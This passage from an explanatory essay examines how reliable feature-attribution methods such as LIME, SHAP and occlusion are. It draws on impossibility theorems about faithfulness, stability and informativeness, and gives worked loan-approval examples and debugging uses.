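where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between two runs of the same method. Suppose repeated LIME runs correlate at 0.8, occlusion gives identical results every time, and the two methods correlate at 0.45. Without noise they would correlate at 0.45/√0.8, or about 0.50. More samples would hardly bring them closer, so nearly all the disagreement is about what to measure.

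In their experiment on census data, Covert and colleagues largely removed the noise by sampling until the confidence intervals were narrow. They explained a model's income predictions for 256 people with 30 methods. Shapley values were fairly close to Banzhaf values and about as close to occlusion, while RISE's summary was far from all three. The way features were removed also mattered. Fixed average values and uniform random draws gave very different explanations from the rest, while the two kinds of marginal draw they tried gave nearly identical ones.

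Rankings can also change because the model has changed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly related, no importance ranking can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, so it follows the importance of features in the model.
- It is stable, so it stays the same when the model is retrained.
- It is complete, so it puts every pair of features in order.

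If income and debt-to-income ratio are interchangeable as predictors, one training run can produce a model that relies more on income, and another a model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful and complete ranking has to differ between the two models, so it isn't stable. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but the averaged rankings included ties.

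Their theorem concerns importance over a whole dataset, not single LIME explanations. It also doesn't show that any explanation is wrong, because each ranking can be correct for the model it describes. But a lender who tells an applicant that income was the main reason for a rejection should know that retraining on the same data might have produced a different reason.

### What scores that add up cannot tell

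In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can infer from a score how a model responds to small changes in a feature. Their main theorem covers methods whose scores are complete and linear. Scores are complete if they add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

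In an invented example, two models predict the chance of loan approval from income alone. Both output 0.2 at the baseline income of $30,000 and 0.7 at the applicant's income of $50,000. The first model's output rises steadily with income, including above $50,000. The second model's output peaks at 0.8 at $45,000 and is falling at $50,000. A complete method gives income a score of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 in both models, although earning slightly more would raise the applicant's predicted chance in the first and lower it in the second.

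Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart. If a rule for reading the scores correctly labels every rising model with a probability of at least 80%, it also labels some falling model as rising with a probability of at least 80%, so in the worst case it is no better than guessing.

The theorem requires a continuous feature, a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood, and a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models do not.

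Other writers have overstated this result. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that no method can be both complete and linear, but SHAP is both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a limit on every attribution method, but it does not cover LIME, occlusion, Banzhaf values or plain gradients, because their scores are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes.

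LIME's exemption has little practical use, though. With $30,000 as the replacement value, LIME and occlusion also give income a score of 0.5 in both models, because they compare only the outputs at $30,000 and $50,000.

Worst cases may be rare among real models. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this objection with a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve. For n = 2 and x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1. If the baseline has an average x of 0 and an average x² of 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1. The slope is positive when a exceeds 0.5, but the score is positive only when a exceeds 2.5, so the score gives the wrong sign for the slope in about 30% of the models.

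They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output. Another was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

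These results are weak evidence about LIME as most people use it. The version in the experiments added Gaussian noise to the raw features, as C-LIME does, and used 100 samples. For images, it scored each pixel separately, whereas LIME normally scores superpixels. The tasks also involved small changes, which suits methods based on a small neighbourhood.

### Does an explanation narrow down the model?

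Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, set a different standard. Suppose an auditor knows only that f belongs to some class of functions, such as decision trees. The prediction f(x) rules out every function with a different output at x, and the explanation then rules out every function that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the remaining functions form a less complex set than the one left by the prediction alone.

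The measure of complexity is how well the set can fit random labels:

R = average of [max over g in the set of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)]

The n points xᵢ are random draws from the data, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can fit any labels has R = 1, and a set with a single function has R = 0. The standard excludes empty explanations such as "The output is 0.7 because the output is 0.7", which is perfectly faithful but rules out nothing beyond what the prediction already ruled out.

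| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions with bounded outputs | functions whose gradients are bounded and change slowly |
| SHAP with marginal draws | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth, if n is large enough |
| Gradient with a guarantee of local stability | – | differentiable functions with bounded gradients |

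The proof for gradients starts with the function that best fits the random labels and changes it in a tiny region around x until its gradient at x matches the explanation. The region contains none of the random points, so the function fits the labels as well as before, and R stays the same.

Günther and colleagues treat LIME only as an approximate gradient and prove nothing about it separately, but the same argument works for LIME. A LIME explanation depends on the model's outputs for a few thousand altered inputs. One can adjust a differentiable function near each of those inputs so that it gives the same outputs, again without changing its values at the random points. LIME is therefore not informative for the class of all differentiable functions.

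This also shows how demanding the standard is. All 5,000 of LIME's recorded outputs would also be uninformative for that class, as would any other finite list of test results. If a function can do anything between the tested inputs, no amount of testing supports a conclusion about other inputs. The failure is due as much to the lack of assumptions about the function as to the explanation methods.

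Fairly modest assumptions can change this. Suppose an applicant's approval score rises by 0.02 for each additional $1,000 of income, and the developer guarantees that this rate changes by at most 0.001 per $1,000. The rate then stays positive for the next $20,000, and $10,000 more income raises the score by at least 0.15. Günther and colleagues call an explanation *locally stable* if it comes with a guarantee of this kind for a region around x. However, someone has to establish the guarantee, and spot checks can't prove it, although they can refute it.

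One could reply that a local explanation concerns one decision and doesn't need to narrow down the whole function. Günther and colleagues correctly answer that methods such as LIME and SHAP query the model at many other inputs, so their scores depend on its outputs there. The scores are still informative, because a LIME score summarises the model's outputs on the inputs that LIME tried, without assuming anything about the rest. The theorem limits what one can infer about inputs that LIME did not try.

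The definition also requires only that complexity fall by some amount, however small. An explanation that barely narrows the possibilities counts as informative, so the positive results don't show that an explanation is useful.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for audits and high-risk uses, including under the European Union's AI Act, unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable.

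### Where a narrower claim is enough

Scores often don't need to be fully faithful to be useful for debugging. When LIME highlights the word "Host" in a newsgroup post, the developer can delete the word and query the model again. If the output changes, the model responds to "Host" in that post, though not necessarily in others. LIME only needs to identify a word worth testing, and a wrong suggestion wastes one query. Developers can also measure whether a repair worked. For example, the crowd workers' deletions raised accuracy on web pages the workers had never seen.

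Gu and colleagues report a similar use with two models that answer questions about pictures. Some of the models' answers wrongly identified an object as present. Masking the regions the search found corrected 94.4% of these errors for one model and 96.0% for the other. Each correction is an observed fact about that picture, but a high success rate is to be expected because the search looked for regions that affect the output.

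It is much harder to show that a model does not use a feature than to show that it does. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who analyzed cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. But a score can also be near zero because positive and negative effects cancel or, with occlusion, because another feature carries the same information.

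For a claim like this, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit change in a feature, and an auditor wants to detect any change of 0.01 or more when the feature increases by up to 0.05. If the output changes that much anywhere in the range, it must differ from the original over a stretch at least 0.01 long, a fifth of the range. A query at a random point in the range therefore has at least a one in five chance of revealing the change, and 11 such queries reveal it more than 91% of the time. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features can change together. For ten features and similar limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000.
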